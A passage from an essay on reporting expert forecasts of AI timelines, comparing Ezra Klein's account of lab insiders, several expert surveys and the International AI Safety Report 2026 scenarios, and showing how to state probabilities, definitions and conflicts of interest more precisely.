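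"Spread" can mean how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree with each other. Adamczewski includes both in the wording he suggests for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In that wording, the median expert thinks the automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and the middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He admits this is a simplification, since nobody in the survey answered a question about 2048.

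By this standard, Klein's claim would read:

> In the couple of months before 4 March 2025, people from AI laboratories and government contacted the columnist Ezra Klein. By his account, they expected AI that can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people, within two to three years. Their names and number are unknown, as are the probability and range of their forecast and how many of their colleagues disagreed. Those who worked for laboratories had a financial interest in the subject, but their share of the group is unknown. Klein's guest, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, thought something like this was quite likely by January 2029 but wasn't sure it would meet the full definition. Buchanan was advising Anthropic by the end of May 2025.

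That is too long for most articles. A shorter version could still note the main gaps in the evidence: "Unnamed people from AI laboratories and government told Ezra Klein in early 2025 that AI would match people at almost any computer task within two to three years. He didn't say how many people told him this or how sure they sounded."

Late dates need the same care. The headline "Experts don't expect AGI until 2050" would leave out at least as much as Klein did. A fuller report of that survey would read:

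> Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts it had chosen for its standing panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts who answered this question or show how far they disagreed about the dates. The panel includes people from the AI industry, but their share is unknown. The Institute published no figure for 2029, but a straight line through the answers suggests about 5%.

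The Forecasting Research Institute gives the definition above in the main text of its post, but a footnote describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than beating nine in ten professionals, so a reporter should check which wording the panellists saw before copying either definition.

### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

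Governments have also attempted a careful statement. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They describe paths for AI up to 2030 ranging from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and write, "There is little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely."

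They then describe four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and call them all plausible. In the first, progress stalls and AI in 2030 still needs a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, recent progress continues, and AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer while people set the direction. In the fourth, progress accelerates and AI systems are comparable to "human-level remote workers". Only the fourth clearly includes something like the reference event, although the OECD sets no limit on cost.

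This describes the event much better than Klein's report does. Readers learn what AI could and couldn't do in each case, and what would have to happen for each case to come about. It also lists its contributors and reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so readers can look for conflicts of interest.

The four scenarios have no probabilities attached. "Plausible" could mean 3% or 40%, and a reader might easily assume that four plausible scenarios have a 25% chance each. "Little expert consensus" is the writing team's judgment of the field, not a survey result, and it doesn't show whether experts are evenly split or a large majority rejects the fourth scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does provide a number that readers can dispute.

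Bengio and colleagues are more precise when they have a poll to cite. They report a pilot study on whether AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Because each group is named with its estimate, a reader can see that the groups disagreed and that neither thought it likely.

Bengio and colleagues had a better reason than Klein for not giving probabilities. Klein was passing on what particular people believed, and could have asked them how sure they were. Bengio and colleagues wanted to help governments facing what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They recommend contingency planning across several scenarios, which a government can start without probabilities, though it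 will need them once it has to divide a budget between the scenarios.

Even a carefully worded report can quickly go out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and that on the current trend it would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. The model that METR evaluated the following month could already complete 3.1-hour tasks 80% of the time.
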